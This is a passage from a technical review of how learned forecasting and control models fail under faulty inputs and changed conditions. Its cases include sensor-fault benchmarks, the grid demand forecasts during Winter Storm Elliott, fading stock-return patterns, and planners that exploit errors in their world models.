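*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) also altered the history and kept the true future, but it stated the size of every fault. Sensors drifted by up to 0.75 standard deviations, picked up noise of up to 1, or produced a single spike of up to 7.5. Others stuck at one value or recorded the data on a stretched or compressed time scale. Gaps removed up to half of the history. The severity varied at random from zero to these limits, and every fault except the gaps affected at most half of the eligible series.

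Both studies used the electrical transformer data set ETTh1 and several of the same types of model, so their results can be compared. The table shows how many times larger the MSE was with faults than without. DLinear is a simple linear model, PatchTST is a transformer model that processes past values in short segments, and the seasonal rule repeats the last full cycle.

| Model | TS-Fault, average of all faults | Windmann and colleagues, worst of eight faults |
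|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1.1 | 1.06 |
| DLinear | 150 | 1.25 |
| Seasonal rule | 231 | 1.29 |
| PatchTST | 190 | 1.31 |
| Chronos (TS-Fault) or Chronos-2 | 371 | 1.45 |

The order is nearly the same, which suggests that TS-Fault found a real difference in how strongly these models react to faulty input. But the increases are more than a hundred times smaller for every model except the GRU. The size of the faults is probably the main reason, though the studies also differ in other ways, such as the length of the history.

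The GRU was steadier than DLinear on these data but less accurate. Its MSE rose from 0.664 without faults to 0.707 under its worst fault, while DLinear's rose from 0.438 to 0.548, so DLinear was more accurate with a faulty sensor than the GRU was with healthy ones. The GRU was less steady on road-traffic data, where its error grew by 28% under its worst fault, compared with 18% for DLinear and 91% for Chronos-2.

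A forecasting model's robustness can depend heavily on the training run. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST three times on air-quality data from Beijing, each time with a different random seed and a new search for the best settings. The three versions had almost the same error on clean test data, with MSEs between 0.330 and 0.338. The worst fault raised the MSE by about 35% in two of them, but by 246% in the third. Testing on clean data did not reveal this difference, as one would expect from D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecified models.

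For that third run, the researchers compared 14 combinations of settings with clean validation errors within 3% of the best. Four of them, which shared a larger internal representation and a high learning rate, were especially sensitive to a single spike. Their worst-fault MSE averaged 2.4 times the clean value, compared with 1.3 times for the other ten. An engineer choosing between models with similar clean errors could therefore often avoid the fragile ones by running such a test first.

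The remedies helped on only some datasets. Adversarial training lowered the average worst-fault ratio from 1.38 to about 1.25 on the Beijing data, where noise did the most harm, so a defence designed for attacks can also help against faults that nobody chose. On the road traffic data, where missing data and stuck sensors mattered more, it raised the ratio slightly.

Rescaling each window involves a trade-off between adapting to real changes and withstanding broken sensors. It reduced the error on clean transformer and traffic data, but raised the average error under the worst fault on all four data sets. A sensor that sticks or drifts distorts the window's mean and standard deviation, which the model then uses to set the level of its forecast.

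Windmann and colleagues based the fault types on documented sensor problems but chose many of the maximum sizes to make the test demanding. The results therefore don't show how often errors of this size occur in practice.

### Newer pretrained models and random noise

TS-Fault identifies its pretrained models only by the 2024 papers that introduced them, without version numbers, so its results may not apply to later versions. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) describes several successors, including Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5. The first Chronos converted each value into one of a fixed set of tokens, like words in a language model, so it may respond differently to extreme values than Chronos-2 does.

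*$t_0$* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) lists the still newer TimesFM 3.0 as the most accurate of 18 pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, a widely used forecasting benchmark. The paper's own model receives a marker for every missing reading and leaves those readings out when it rescales the data. TS-Fault fills its gaps with substitute values, which could mislead a model that would have handled the gaps if they had been marked as missing.

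Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 have at least been tested with random noise. In *EIDOS*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) added it to the histories in all 97 forecasting tasks of GIFT-Eval, which cover energy, transport, finance and other fields. They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole probability forecast and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. A score of 1 means the forecast did as well as the seasonal rule, and lower is better. EIDOS is also the name of their own pretrained model, which learns to predict both future values and an internal summary of the future.

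| Noise added to the history | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 | EIDOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 0.515 | 0.547 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.523 | 0.581 | 0.581 |
| 0.4 standard deviations | 0.583 | 0.657 | 0.621 |
| 0.8 standard deviations | 0.725 | 0.797 | 0.720 |
| Spikes in 20% of readings | 0.986 | 1.074 | 0.925 |

With noise of 0.8 standard deviations, the error of Chronos-2 rose by 51% and that of Moirai 2.0 by 55%. This is a lot of noise, with nearly two-thirds of the variance of the original series. The errors rose steadily as the noise increased. At 0.2 standard deviations, the error of Chronos-2 was only 9% higher than on clean data.

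Spikes did more harm than random noise. When spikes of eight standard deviations, up or down, affected a fifth of all readings, the errors of Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 roughly doubled. Random noise largely cancels out over a long history, but large spikes inflate the standard deviation that these models use to rescale the window.

Zhou and colleagues present EIDOS as more robust than Chronos-2 because its error grew more slowly, rising by only 32% under the strongest ordinary noise. But EIDOS started with a higher error, so Chronos-2 was still more accurate with noise of 0.6 standard deviations, and EIDOS led by less than 1% at 0.8. With spikes, the two models were equally accurate when 15% of the readings were affected, and EIDOS was clearly better only at 20%. Unless the data are very noisy, a user would still get better forecasts from Chronos-2.

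## How have forecasts of real demand and real markets failed when conditions changed?

Researchers choose the size of a synthetic fault, so only real failures show how much conditions change in practice and what consequences the errors have. Failures in electricity forecasting are unusually well documented because grid operators forecast demand every day, measure the outcome and have to explain themselves to regulators after an emergency. Share-price forecasts are harder to judge because they can look accurate without containing any useful information, and a useful forecast can stop working because people use it.

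### Winter Storm Elliott

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought a sudden, deep freeze to the eastern two-thirds of the United States. PJM, the largest US grid operator, expected demand to peak at about 127,000 MW on 23 December, but it reached about 136,000 MW. The table compares forecasts made the day before with actual peaks for PJM, MISO and ERCOT. MISO runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, and ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid. The PJM figures come from its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), and the others come from S&P Global (2023).

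| Operator and day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error, as a share of actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | 6.6% |
| PJM, 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | 7.2% |
| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5.6% |
| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8.0% |

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers the central plains, reported a 9% forecast error on the day it set a winter demand record of 47,157 MW. Operators normally aim for an error of 3% or less, and PJM had missed that target only once between 1 and 23 December.

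*Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) is a joint report by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid. It compares demand forecasts made one to four days ahead by the eight operators at the centre of the emergency. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December. Only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high.

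That last figure matters more than the averages because an operator that runs short can usually buy power from its neighbours. This works well when its own forecast is too low and theirs are too high, but during Elliott nearly every operator had planned for too little demand at the same time.

### What the models had learned from

PJM's forecasts came largely from models fitted to data. Three companies supplied weather forecasts for 28 weather stations. A set of models trained on three years of records then predicted demand from the weather, the day of the week and the holiday calendar. PJM took a weighted average of these predictions, and its staff adjusted the result by hand. Other operators used similar methods, and most of the models that FERC and NERC examined also used three years of historical data.

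The training data for PJM's models ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022. *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023) lists the ten highest winter peaks in PJM's history, and all ten came before that period, the most recent in January 2019. The training data also contained only three Christmases, and in none of those years did Christmas Eve fall on a Saturday, as it did in 2022.

The peak itself was not unusual, as PJM had estimated before the winter that demand would reach about 136,900 MW in a normal season. But the combination of bitter cold, a holiday weekend and an exceptionally fast drop in temperature was new. In some areas the temperature fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours, compared with a previous PJM record of 22 °F (12 °C), according to S&P Global.

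Electricity demand usually falls when schools and businesses close for a holiday, but cold weather raises it. PJM's forecasts had often been too high at Christmas, so its staff had developed ways to correct for that. On 22 December they raised the next day's forecast from 124,600 to 127,000 MW because of the storm, which removed about a fifth of the error the earlier forecast would have had.

On the morning of 23 December, demand was below the forecast. The forecasters concluded that the holiday was keeping it low and would again the next day. Then the cold front arrived, and demand rose from about 88,000 MW before dawn to about 131,000 MW in the early evening, even though PJM was already paying some customers to use less.

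Sotkiewicz shows how the forecast for 8 a.m. on 24 December changed as these readings came in:

| Time of the forecast | Forecast for 8 a.m. on 24 December (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 5:45 a.m. | 119,745 | −8.6% |
| 23 December, 5:45 p.m. | 120,177 | −8.3% |
| 23 December, 11:45 p.m. | 126,155 | −3.7% |
| 24 December, 5:45 a.m. | 129,244 | −1.4% |

Twelve hours of new data removed most of the forecast error. But some power plants take longer than that to start, so a good forecast at dawn was of limited use for deciding which plants to run.

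Sotkiewicz argues that PJM should have looked at the weather and ignored the calendar. He points to 30 January 2014, a similarly cold day when demand peaked at 136,437 MW. Using that figure as the forecast for 23 December would have come within 0.4% of the actual peak. However, he picked this comparison after the storm, when the actual peak was already known. Using 7 January 2014, another extremely cold day, would have given a forecast of 142,980 MW, which was 5% too high.

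PJM notes that rooftop solar panels, data centres and new appliances change how demand responds to temperature. A longer record contains more cold days, but its older data come from before these changes. Capponi and colleagues analysed the same trade-off for stock returns.

In its planning for the winter, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies about ten million people, estimated how customers' demand responds to temperature from the previous three years of data, then applied that estimate to temperatures going back to 1960. The longer record shows how often severe cold occurs, but if those three years had no severe cold, the model still has to extrapolate demand for the days that matter most.

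### How cold makes demand rise faster

Extrapolating from mild winters is likely to give too low a forecast of electricity demand in severe cold. A heat pump moves heat into a house from the air outside, but when that air is very cold it needs help from an electric resistance heater, which uses far more power. FERC and NERC say that hourly electricity demand in homes with heat pumps can be four times as high at −10 °F (−23 °C) as at freezing point.

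Suppose a home uses 3 kW for heating at 0 °C and 4.5 kW at −10 °C, the coldest temperature in the training data. A straight line through those points gives about 6.5 kW at −23 °C. If the home actually uses four times as much at −23 °C as at 0 °C, it needs 12 kW. The model could fit every day in its training data and still forecast little more than half of the heating demand at −23 °C.

The speed of the drop also matters. In ordinary cold, heaters switch on and off at different times. If 1,000 homes have 10 kW heaters and 40% of them are running at any moment, they use 4 MW. After a sudden drop, all the heaters may run continuously, and the same homes would then use 10 MW. A model whose only input is the current temperature makes the same forecast whether the temperature fell over a week or an afternoon.

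TVA's models included an average of the last 72 hours' temperatures, weighted toward the most recent hours. This should help in a long cold spell, because buildings cool slowly. But TVA recorded a drop of 46 °F (26 °C) in five hours. The average would have lagged behind the actual temperature and may have lowered the demand forecast just as the heaters came on.

Wind adds to the effect by cooling buildings faster. In a review of the whole winter, PJM (2023) found a correlation of about 75% between daily peak demand and wind-adjusted temperature, which means a straight-line fit would explain a little over half of the variation in peak demand. SPP told S&P Global that it had too little historical data on extreme wind chill to know how it would affect demand. It also said that expected snow and ice, which never came, may have lowered its models' forecasts.

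PJM also considered whether more of its customers had switched to electric heating, but it found no change large enough to explain the error. Existing heating systems could have behaved differently in such weather, so heating may still have contributed.

### Was the weather forecast wrong?

A demand model can be right about the relation between weather and demand and still fail because someone gave it the wrong weather. Write $y$ for actual demand, $\hat{w}$ for the forecast weather, $w$ for the weather that occurred and $f$ for the demand model. The error then splits into two parts:

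$$y-f(\hat{w}) = \underbrace{\big(y-f(w)\big)}_{\text{demand model}} + \underbrace{\big(f(w)-f(\hat{w})\big)}_{\text{weather forecast}}$$

An operator can measure how much of the error came from the weather forecast by running the model again with the recorded weather. Forecasters call this a backcast. For example, if the original forecast was 127,000 MW, the backcast 132,000 MW and actual demand 136,000 MW, the weather forecast accounts for 5,000 MW of the error and the demand model for 4,000 MW.

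After Winter Storm Elliott, several operators corrected the temperatures in their demand forecasts. FERC and NERC report that the forecasts were still wrong, so temperature errors can't be the whole explanation. Because the operators corrected only temperature, a mistaken forecast of wind or snow would still count as an error of the demand model.

Weather forecasts contributed to the errors. An ERCOT executive said the cold came "deeper and quicker" than the national weather models had predicted. In its own review, which Utility Dive quotes, SPP attributed part of the error to the weather forecast and said the models need to handle snow and extreme wind chill better.

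A change of forecasting system also contributed to the Texas error. On 6 December ERCOT had installed an upgrade to its main system, and the new forecasts counted the effect of holidays twice. ERCOT noticed this before the storm and used other forecasts instead, including those from a backup system whose models relied on a single weather provider. The company that supplied the upgrade denies that its software was at fault and says that ERCOT had not had time to test it thoroughly. Whoever was at fault, the switch to a weaker backup could have caused a large part of the 8% error, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to learned models failing in unfamiliar weather.

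New England's grid operator, by contrast, forecast the Christmas Eve peak almost exactly. A spokesperson suggested that this was because New Englanders depend less on electric heating and temperatures there were probably closer to normal, so the models had more relevant history. This fits the explanation that unfamiliar inputs make forecasts fail, although one region's success can't prove it.

### Would a better forecast have prevented the emergency?

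Power plant failures probably used up more of PJM's spare capacity on 23 December than the error in its demand forecast did. PJM began the day with about 158,000 MW of capacity for an expected peak of 127,000 MW, a margin of 31,000 MW. Demand exceeded the forecast by 9,000 MW, while unplanned plant outages grew by 21,000 MW, from about 12,000 MW to 33,000 MW. If the 158,000 MW already excluded the plants that were out of service that morning, the extra demand and new outages together used up nearly the whole margin, and the outages accounted for about 70% of the loss.

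Conditions were worse the next morning, when about 47,000 MW of capacity was unavailable and 24% of the fleet was on forced outage, compared with a normal winter rate of 4.7%. PJM had allowed for more failures than usual, but recent cold spells had suggested a rate of only 5% to 10%.

A perfect demand forecast would have given PJM a reason to order more plants to start in advance. This might have helped, since about 3,000 MW of capacity needed more notice than PJM could give on the evening of 23 December. But many of the extra plants might also have failed. PJM learned of 92% of outages less than an hour ahead or after they had happened.

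PJM avoided cutting off customers, but TVA, Duke Energy and other operators in the Southeast disconnected more than 5,400 MW of demand in total. Hundreds of thousands of customers lost power for several hours in freezing weather. At the worst moment, unplanned failures during the storm had put 90,500 MW of generation across the eastern grid out of service.

Some of the worst predictions that week were made without machine learning. PJM assumed that frozen wells would reduce Appalachian gas production by 2 to 3 billion cubic feet a day, as in earlier cold spells, but the loss was about 10 billion. More than three-quarters of the generating units that failed because of freezing did so above their documented minimum operating temperatures. PJM also called on large customers who had agreed to reduce their use on request. It expected them to cut 4,336 MW on 23 December, but they cut about 1,100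 MW.

Engineers and managers, like the models, were misled by experience from milder conditions, and their errors were often larger in percentage terms. Gas production fell at least three times as much as PJM expected, while the demand forecast missed by 7%. Winter Storm Elliott is therefore good evidence that learned models fail in unfamiliar conditions, but it gives little reason to think they fail worse than other ways of making predictions.

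### Planning for a forecast that may be wrong

Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for Texas and federal energy regulators, objects to judging forecasts by their average error. She told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". A forecast with a low average error can still be badly wrong on the coldest day of the year, which may be the only day customers lose power.

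Errors in the two directions also have different costs. If the forecast is too high, the operator pays for plants that it doesn't need. If the forecast is too low, it may not have time to start the plants that it does need. Suppose that each missing megawatt costs nine times as much as each spare one. The cheapest plan is then to prepare for a level that demand has a 90% chance of staying below:

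$$\frac{9}{9+1}=0.9$$

That level is hard to estimate because errors on ordinary days are a poor guide, as error bands were during the French lockdown. Ordinary errors might suggest that PJM needs only an extra 2%, or about 2,500 MW, but during Winter Storm Elliott it needed 9,000 MW.

Even so, two operators, one in Kentucky and one in South Carolina, added a crude allowance for forecast error and had the smallest errors of the eight on 24 December. Almost every forecast was too low that day, so an allowance was bound to help. On average days it would make the forecast worse, and this would happen many times a year.

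### Adapting to a lockdown

The French lockdown that began in March 2020 lasted for weeks, giving models more time to learn from the new conditions than a storm does. Obst and colleagues recorded a rise in forecast error from about 1% to about 5% and tested ways to reduce it.

Their original model added up separate effects, such as those of temperature, the day of the week and recent demand. They kept the shape of each effect but let its size change over time, using a Kalman filter, a method that revises its estimates whenever a new observation arrives. If $g(x_t)$ is the list of effects at time $t$ and $\theta_t$ holds a scale factor for each, the forecast is $\theta_t^{\top}g(x_t)$ and the update is

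$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+K_t\big(y_t-\theta_t^{\top}g(x_t)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the latest forecast error, and $K_t$ determines how strongly each scale factor reacts to it. The filter estimates only a few numbers, so it can adapt with far less data than training a new model would take. The adapted models had clearly smaller errors during the lockdown than the original model.

Suppose, in a simplified case with a single scale factor, the filter corrects 30% of the remaining error each day. If demand suddenly falls to 10% below the forecast, the error shrinks to 7% after one day, 3.4% after three and 0.8% after a week. A stronger correction would reduce the error faster, but it would also make the model adjust too much after a single unusual day.

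During Elliott, reacting to recent errors at first made matters worse. PJM's staff saw low demand on the morning of 23 December and assumed it would continue, much as a filter would have done. That assumption would have been sound in the second week of a lockdown, but it was wrong a few hours before an Arctic front. Recent errors are useful only if their cause persists, and neither a filter nor a forecaster can tell from the errors alone whether it will.

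### Cold weather after Elliott

PJM did better in the next serious cold spell, in January 2024. Its forecasts were consistently within 3% of peak demand, according to PA Environment Daily (2024), and forced outages peaked at 16,119 MW, about a third of the level during Elliott in 2022. By then a three-year training period would have included Elliott. But the 2024 cold spell did not fall at Christmas, so the improvement could have come from better models, easier conditions or both.

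Two years later, the error was in the opposite direction. PJM overestimated demand during a storm named Fern in late January 2026, even though demand was among its highest ever. RTO Insider's *load forecast error* news page reports relatively high errors for the storm, whereas PJM's error for hourly peaks had fallen to 1.17% in November 2025. Again, very low error in a mild month did not mean the forecasts would be accurate in a storm.

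The models, or the people adjusting them, may have overestimated demand because they had learned too much from Elliott. Other explanations are just as plausible, such as businesses closing because of the snow or a weather forecast that was too cold. Overestimating demand was at least safer than underestimating it.

SPP also came through that storm without cutting power across its region. Demand peaked at about 46,000 MW on 26 January, according to OK Energy Today's *SPP credits “coordination” for preventing power outages during winter storm* (2026). That was slightly below the record set during Elliott, so this time its models' training data could have included demand at that level.

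### The missing comparison

An error of 7% shows that a forecast failed, but not whether a different method would have done better. Testing that would require giving several models the same weather forecasts, limiting them to data from before the storm and comparing their errors. One model could have three years of history and another ten. A third could include wind chill and how fast the temperature dropped, and a fourth could be a simple rule, such as copying demand from the most similar day on record.

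The comparison should cover ordinary days too. A rule that always added 7% would have been nearly perfect for PJM on 23 and 24 December but failed badly during the rest of the month. Sotkiewicz's example from 2014 has the same weakness until someone tests a fixed method for choosing the similar day.

Case reports also come from a biased sample, because regulators investigate emergencies but rarely study unusual days when the forecast was right. The reports are valuable for tracing how a failure happened step by step, but an engineer can't use them to estimate what share of unusual days end in a large error.

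### Why a low error on tomorrow's price means little

In finance the comparison is easy to make, and it is often devastating. Most share prices change by only a percent or two from one day to the next, so a forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's is always close. Suppose that a share trades around $1,000, that its price has a standard deviation of $200 over several years, and that daily changes have a standard deviation of $15. Repeating today's price gives an RMSE of about $15. By a common measure of fit, the share of the variance explained, it scores

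$$1-\frac{15^2}{200^2}\approx 99.4\%$$

The forecasts give no information about whether the price will rise or fall, even though on a chart they would be almost indistinguishable from the actual prices.

Even a very valuable forecast barely improves the RMSE. If a model could explain 1% of the variance in daily changes, its RMSE would be $15 \times \sqrt{0.99}$, or about $14.92, which is only eight cents lower than that of a worthless forecast. It would predict the direction correctly on roughly 53% of days, assuming that forecasts and changes are normally distributed. Someone who traded on it every day, betting more when the forecast change was larger, could expect an average yearly profit of about 1.6 times its standard deviation before costs, which professional investors would consider excellent.

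A low RMSE on clean data therefore wouldn't show that the share-price forecasts that Mode and Hoque attacked were any good to begin with.

Forecasting price levels also exposes a model to unfamiliar inputs unnecessarily. If a share doubles in value over ten years, many of its later prices will be higher than any in the early data. Daily percentage changes stay in much the same range, so a model that uses them has to extrapolate less. But they are much harder to predict, and a chart of the results looks far less impressive.

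### Why patterns in returns fade

Suppose a researcher discovers that a share tends to rise by 1% every Tuesday. Traders who learn of this will buy on Monday and sell on Tuesday evening. Their buying raises Monday's price and their selling lowers Tuesday's, so the gain shrinks. More traders join in until the remaining gain hardly covers trading costs and risk. A model trained on the old data will still forecast a 1% rise, but it will be wrong because traders acting on that forecast have changed the relation between inputs and outcomes.

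*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, is the standard measurement of this effect. They collected 97 company characteristics that published studies had found to predict stock returns, such as recent price gains or a low share price relative to the company's assets. For each characteristic, they followed a portfolio that bought the shares with high predicted returns and bet against those with low ones. They then compared each portfolio's returns during the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

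The average return was 26% lower between the end of the original study period and publication than during the study period, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 1% a month in the original study would have earned about 0.74% a month before publication and 0.42% afterwards.

The first drop came before publication, so readers of the published study can't have caused it. Much of it may be due to luck, because researchers try many possible predictors and publish the ones that look best, some of which only looked good by chance. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on this effect, since part of the drop may come from investors who discovered the pattern on their own. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publication. In support of this, they found that returns held up better among shares that are risky or expensive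 to trade, where a pattern is harder to exploit.

*Anomalies across the globe* (2020), by Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller, examined 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. Traders in other markets could face higher costs or pay less attention to academic research, or something else about the US market could have caused part of the decline there. Publication doesn't automatically eliminate a pattern, and even in the US more than 40% of the average return survived.

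Patterns can also break suddenly when many investors use similar models. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo examined one such episode by simulating a simple strategy that buys shares that have just done worse than the market and bets against those that have just done better. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. The strategy lost 6.85% over the three days from 7 August 2007, then regained most of that on the fourth day.

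The market as a whole had no comparable upheaval on those days. Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, which moved prices against every other fund with similar holdings and forced some of them to sell too. They inferred this from the pattern of simulated losses and had no access to the funds' trading records, so it remains a hypothesis. If they are right, a model could have described every company correctly and still lost money because too many other people had built the same model.

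### Tests after a model's training cutoff

Pretrained forecasting models and language models make it harder to tell whether a trading method works. If a language model was trained on news up to the end of 2024, its training data includes coverage of the market crash of March 2020. When a researcher tests it on trading through that month, it may reproduce information from that coverage instead of predicting the crash. Removing the dates doesn't entirely solve this, since the names of companies and events may still identify the period. The cleanest test uses only data from after the model's training ended.

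*Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that the high returns of trading agents built on language models largely disappear when the agents are tested on periods after the models' training data ends. The agents had seemed to cope with changing markets partly because the training data already covered those changes.

*StockBench* (2025) avoided the problem by testing agents on 20 large US companies from March to June 2025. Each day the agents received prices, company accounts and news, and decided what to buy or sell. Most struggled to beat an investor who bought all 20 stocks and held them. That investor earned about 0.4%, while the best agent earned about 2.5%.

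The gap of two percentage points is too small to show skill over four months. If chance alone typically puts an agent 1.5 percentage points ahead of or behind the simple strategy in a month, the typical difference over four months is 3 points. With more than a dozen agents in the test, at least one would probably have come out well ahead by luck. The developers have also replaced the models that these agents used, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do. A fair test can use only results from after a model's training ends, and by the time there are enough of them to be convincing, the model is likely to be obsolete.

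Models trained only on numbers have had trouble with markets too. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) found that general-purpose pretrained forecasting models predicted daily stock returns poorly, even after further training on financial data. Similar models trained on financial data from the start did considerably better. Daily cycles and other patterns that recur in electricity use, traffic and weather evidently don't help much in predicting returns, where traders would quickly exploit any cycle so easy to see.

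### Demand has physical causes

After Winter Storm Elliott, engineers could identify factors missing from their models, such as wind chill, the extra power that heat pumps use in severe cold and the effect of a sudden temperature drop. These effects don't change when people learn about them. Publishing a PJM forecast doesn't alter how fast a house loses heat, so a model updated with data from one storm has a fair chance of doing better in the next.

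Forecasts can slightly change the demand they predict. When PJM expects a shortage, it lowers demand by asking the public to save electricity and paying large customers to use less. On 24 December, these payments reduced demand by about 2,400 MW, or less than 2% of the peak, and PJM could add this amount back when it checked its forecast.

A trader can't correct past data in a comparable way. Trades on a pattern have already changed the prices, so the profit it would have earned if nobody had traded on it is unknown. Adding the missing cause to the model doesn't fix this either. If the cause is that other traders have found the same pattern, they can also discover a better model of their behaviour and trade against it.

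## Why is a wrong prediction more dangerous inside a controller?

When PJM's models forecast too little demand in December 2022, its staff could adjust the forecast by hand, and its operators could fall back on spare plants and voluntary cuts in demand. The driving planner in *SAFER* (2026) chooses a new action ten times a second, so nobody can check a prediction before the vehicle acts on it. A bad steering decision also changes the car's position, which the next prediction has to start from, whereas a bad demand forecast doesn't change the weather.

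In a closed loop, sensors measure the state of the system and the controller uses the measurements to choose its next action. This feedback can turn a small prediction error into a crash, but it can also correct a large error before it matters.

### The controller's actions create its next inputs

A learned dynamics model is trained on data from whoever was controlling the machine at the time, often a careful human. A new controller reaches other states and tries other controls, so the data distribution shifts even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on such models, distinguishes this shift from changes in the environment.

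Suppose the human drivers in the training data stayed within 20 cm of the lane's center. A small steering error puts the car 25 cm off, where the camera's view is slightly unfamiliar. The next steering decision is a little worse, and the car drifts further. A held-out test on the human drives can't detect this drift because it includes only positions the human drivers reached.

Plenty of data from a dangerous place may not help either. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, using a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. They trained a dynamics model on drives without collisions. Many of these drives passed close to an obstacle, but the steering there hardly varied, because drives with a wrong turn ended in a crash and were left out. A given change in steering turns the simulated vehicle by the same amount everywhere,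 but the model underestimated this effect near the obstacle. The error grew as the steering moved further from what the drivers had done.

Let $d$ be the distance between a new control and one in the data. If the true outcome changes by at least $m$ per unit of $d$, the model's prediction changes by at most $\ell$, and the model's error at the familiar control is $e_0$, then its error at the new control is at least

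$$(m-\ell)\,d - e_0$$

For example, if a hard turn moves the vehicle 1 m sideways but the model predicts 20 cm, the prediction is 80 cm too low. It also looks like a prediction for an ordinary safe drive, so a check for unfamiliar predictions may not flag it.

Yu and colleagues used three such checks to block dangerous steering by a driver that chose its controls at random. With the original model, 38%, 60% and 91% of simulated drives were safe, depending on the check. Training the model to respond more strongly to steering raised these figures to 44%, 80% and 96%. On a real robot, whose model had learned from an hour of collision-free driving, the success rates rose from 15% to 75%, from 24% to 38% and from 90% to 100%, in 50 trials each. The weak response to steering was therefore a cause of collisions, but this training doesn't guarantee that the model will correctly predict the effect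 of an untried turn.

### Searching for the best plan finds the model's mistakes

Many controllers use a planner, a program that uses a model to predict the results of many action sequences and carries out the one with the best prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that a sequence will go well, the planner is more likely to choose it. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this planner overfitting, and others call it model exploitation.

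A planner can choose an overrated plan even if the model's errors are as often too pessimistic as too optimistic. Suppose it compares 100 familiar plans, each worth 10 points, with some unfamiliar ones, each worth 5. The predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones. A single unfamiliar plan has only about a 4% chance of looking best. With 100 unfamiliar plans, the chance that one of them looks best is about 98%, and the winner typically has a predicted value of about 12.5 but is worth only 5. *SAFER* calls this the optimizer's curse, after work by Smith and Winkler, and notes that the overrated plans are typically ones that the training data don't cover.

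This partly repairs the weakest step in the 2020 argument by Knuth and colleagues, which generalizes from deliberate attacks to any departure from the training data. Even without an attacker, a planner searches through possible actions much as an attacker searches through perturbations. The planner looks for a high predicted value rather than a large error, and it can only choose actions that the machine can perform. Still, average error on past data is a poor guide to the error of the plan the planner chooses.

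*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measured the effect on simulated robots whose planners ranked plans with a scorer learned from preferences between examples. The search works the same way as it does with a learned dynamics model. Searching harder lowered the true score on every task except opening a window. When the planners ranked plans by the true score instead, searching harder maintained or improved the result on every task but one.

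Ordinary test results were poor predictors of how well a scorer would rank the planner's proposals. One scorer for a drawer task was right on 88% of held-out examples, but its ranking of the plans the planner considered had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking. Another scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 on its labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's own proposals.

A more powerful planner isn't always more overoptimistic. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a simulated navigation task. All of them overestimated returns, by about 2.1 for 10-step plans and about 2.5 for 30-step plans. A planner that combined gradients with random sampling overestimated them no more than one that only sampled. Part of the error arose because the researchers had trained the value estimates to lean high.

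*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is almost unavoidable in principle. It calls a model exploitable if the model wrongly ranks a worse way of behaving above a better one. If a system has finitely many states and actions and the planner can vary its behaviour continuously, then every model that doesn't rank all behaviours correctly is exploitable, apart from trivial cases. However, the wrongly ranked behaviours may differ by a negligible amount.

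The paper therefore also asks how far ahead a planner can look without risking a serious mistake. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $V$ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. The model can't reverse the order of two behaviours by more than a tolerance $t$ on both sides if the planning horizon is shorter than

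$$\sqrt{t/V}$$

With $t = 1$ and $V = 0.01$, the limit is about 10 steps, or one second for a planner that acts ten times a second. The exact limit is 11 steps, and no better guarantee is possible from these quantities alone. Looking ten times as far ahead requires a model 100 times as accurate. A test set can't supply $V$, because $V$ covers the worst case over all states and actions, not just the recorded ones.

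Engineers can reduce exploitation by running the chosen plans, recording where they fail and retraining the model on those cases. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends this, but the method requires a machine that can fail without hurting anyone. Engineers can instead keep the planner close to the training data, as Knuth and colleagues do.

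### How errors accumulate

To predict 50 steps ahead, a dynamics model uses each prediction as the input to the next. Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the learned model, and let $e_k$ be the distance between the true state $x_k$ and the predicted state $\hat x_k$ after $k$ steps with the same controls $u_k$. Adding and subtracting $f(\hat x_k,u_k)$ gives

$$e_{k+1} \le \underbrace{\lVert f(x_k,u_k)-f(\hat x_k,u_k)\rVert}_{\le\, L\,e_k} + \underbrace{\lVert f(\hat x_k,u_k)-\hat f(\hat x_k,u_k)\rVert}_{\le\, c}$$

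Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics with respect to the state, and $c$ is the largest error the model makes in a single step. If the first prediction starts from the correct state, then $e_1 \le c$, $e_2 \le c + Lc$, and in general

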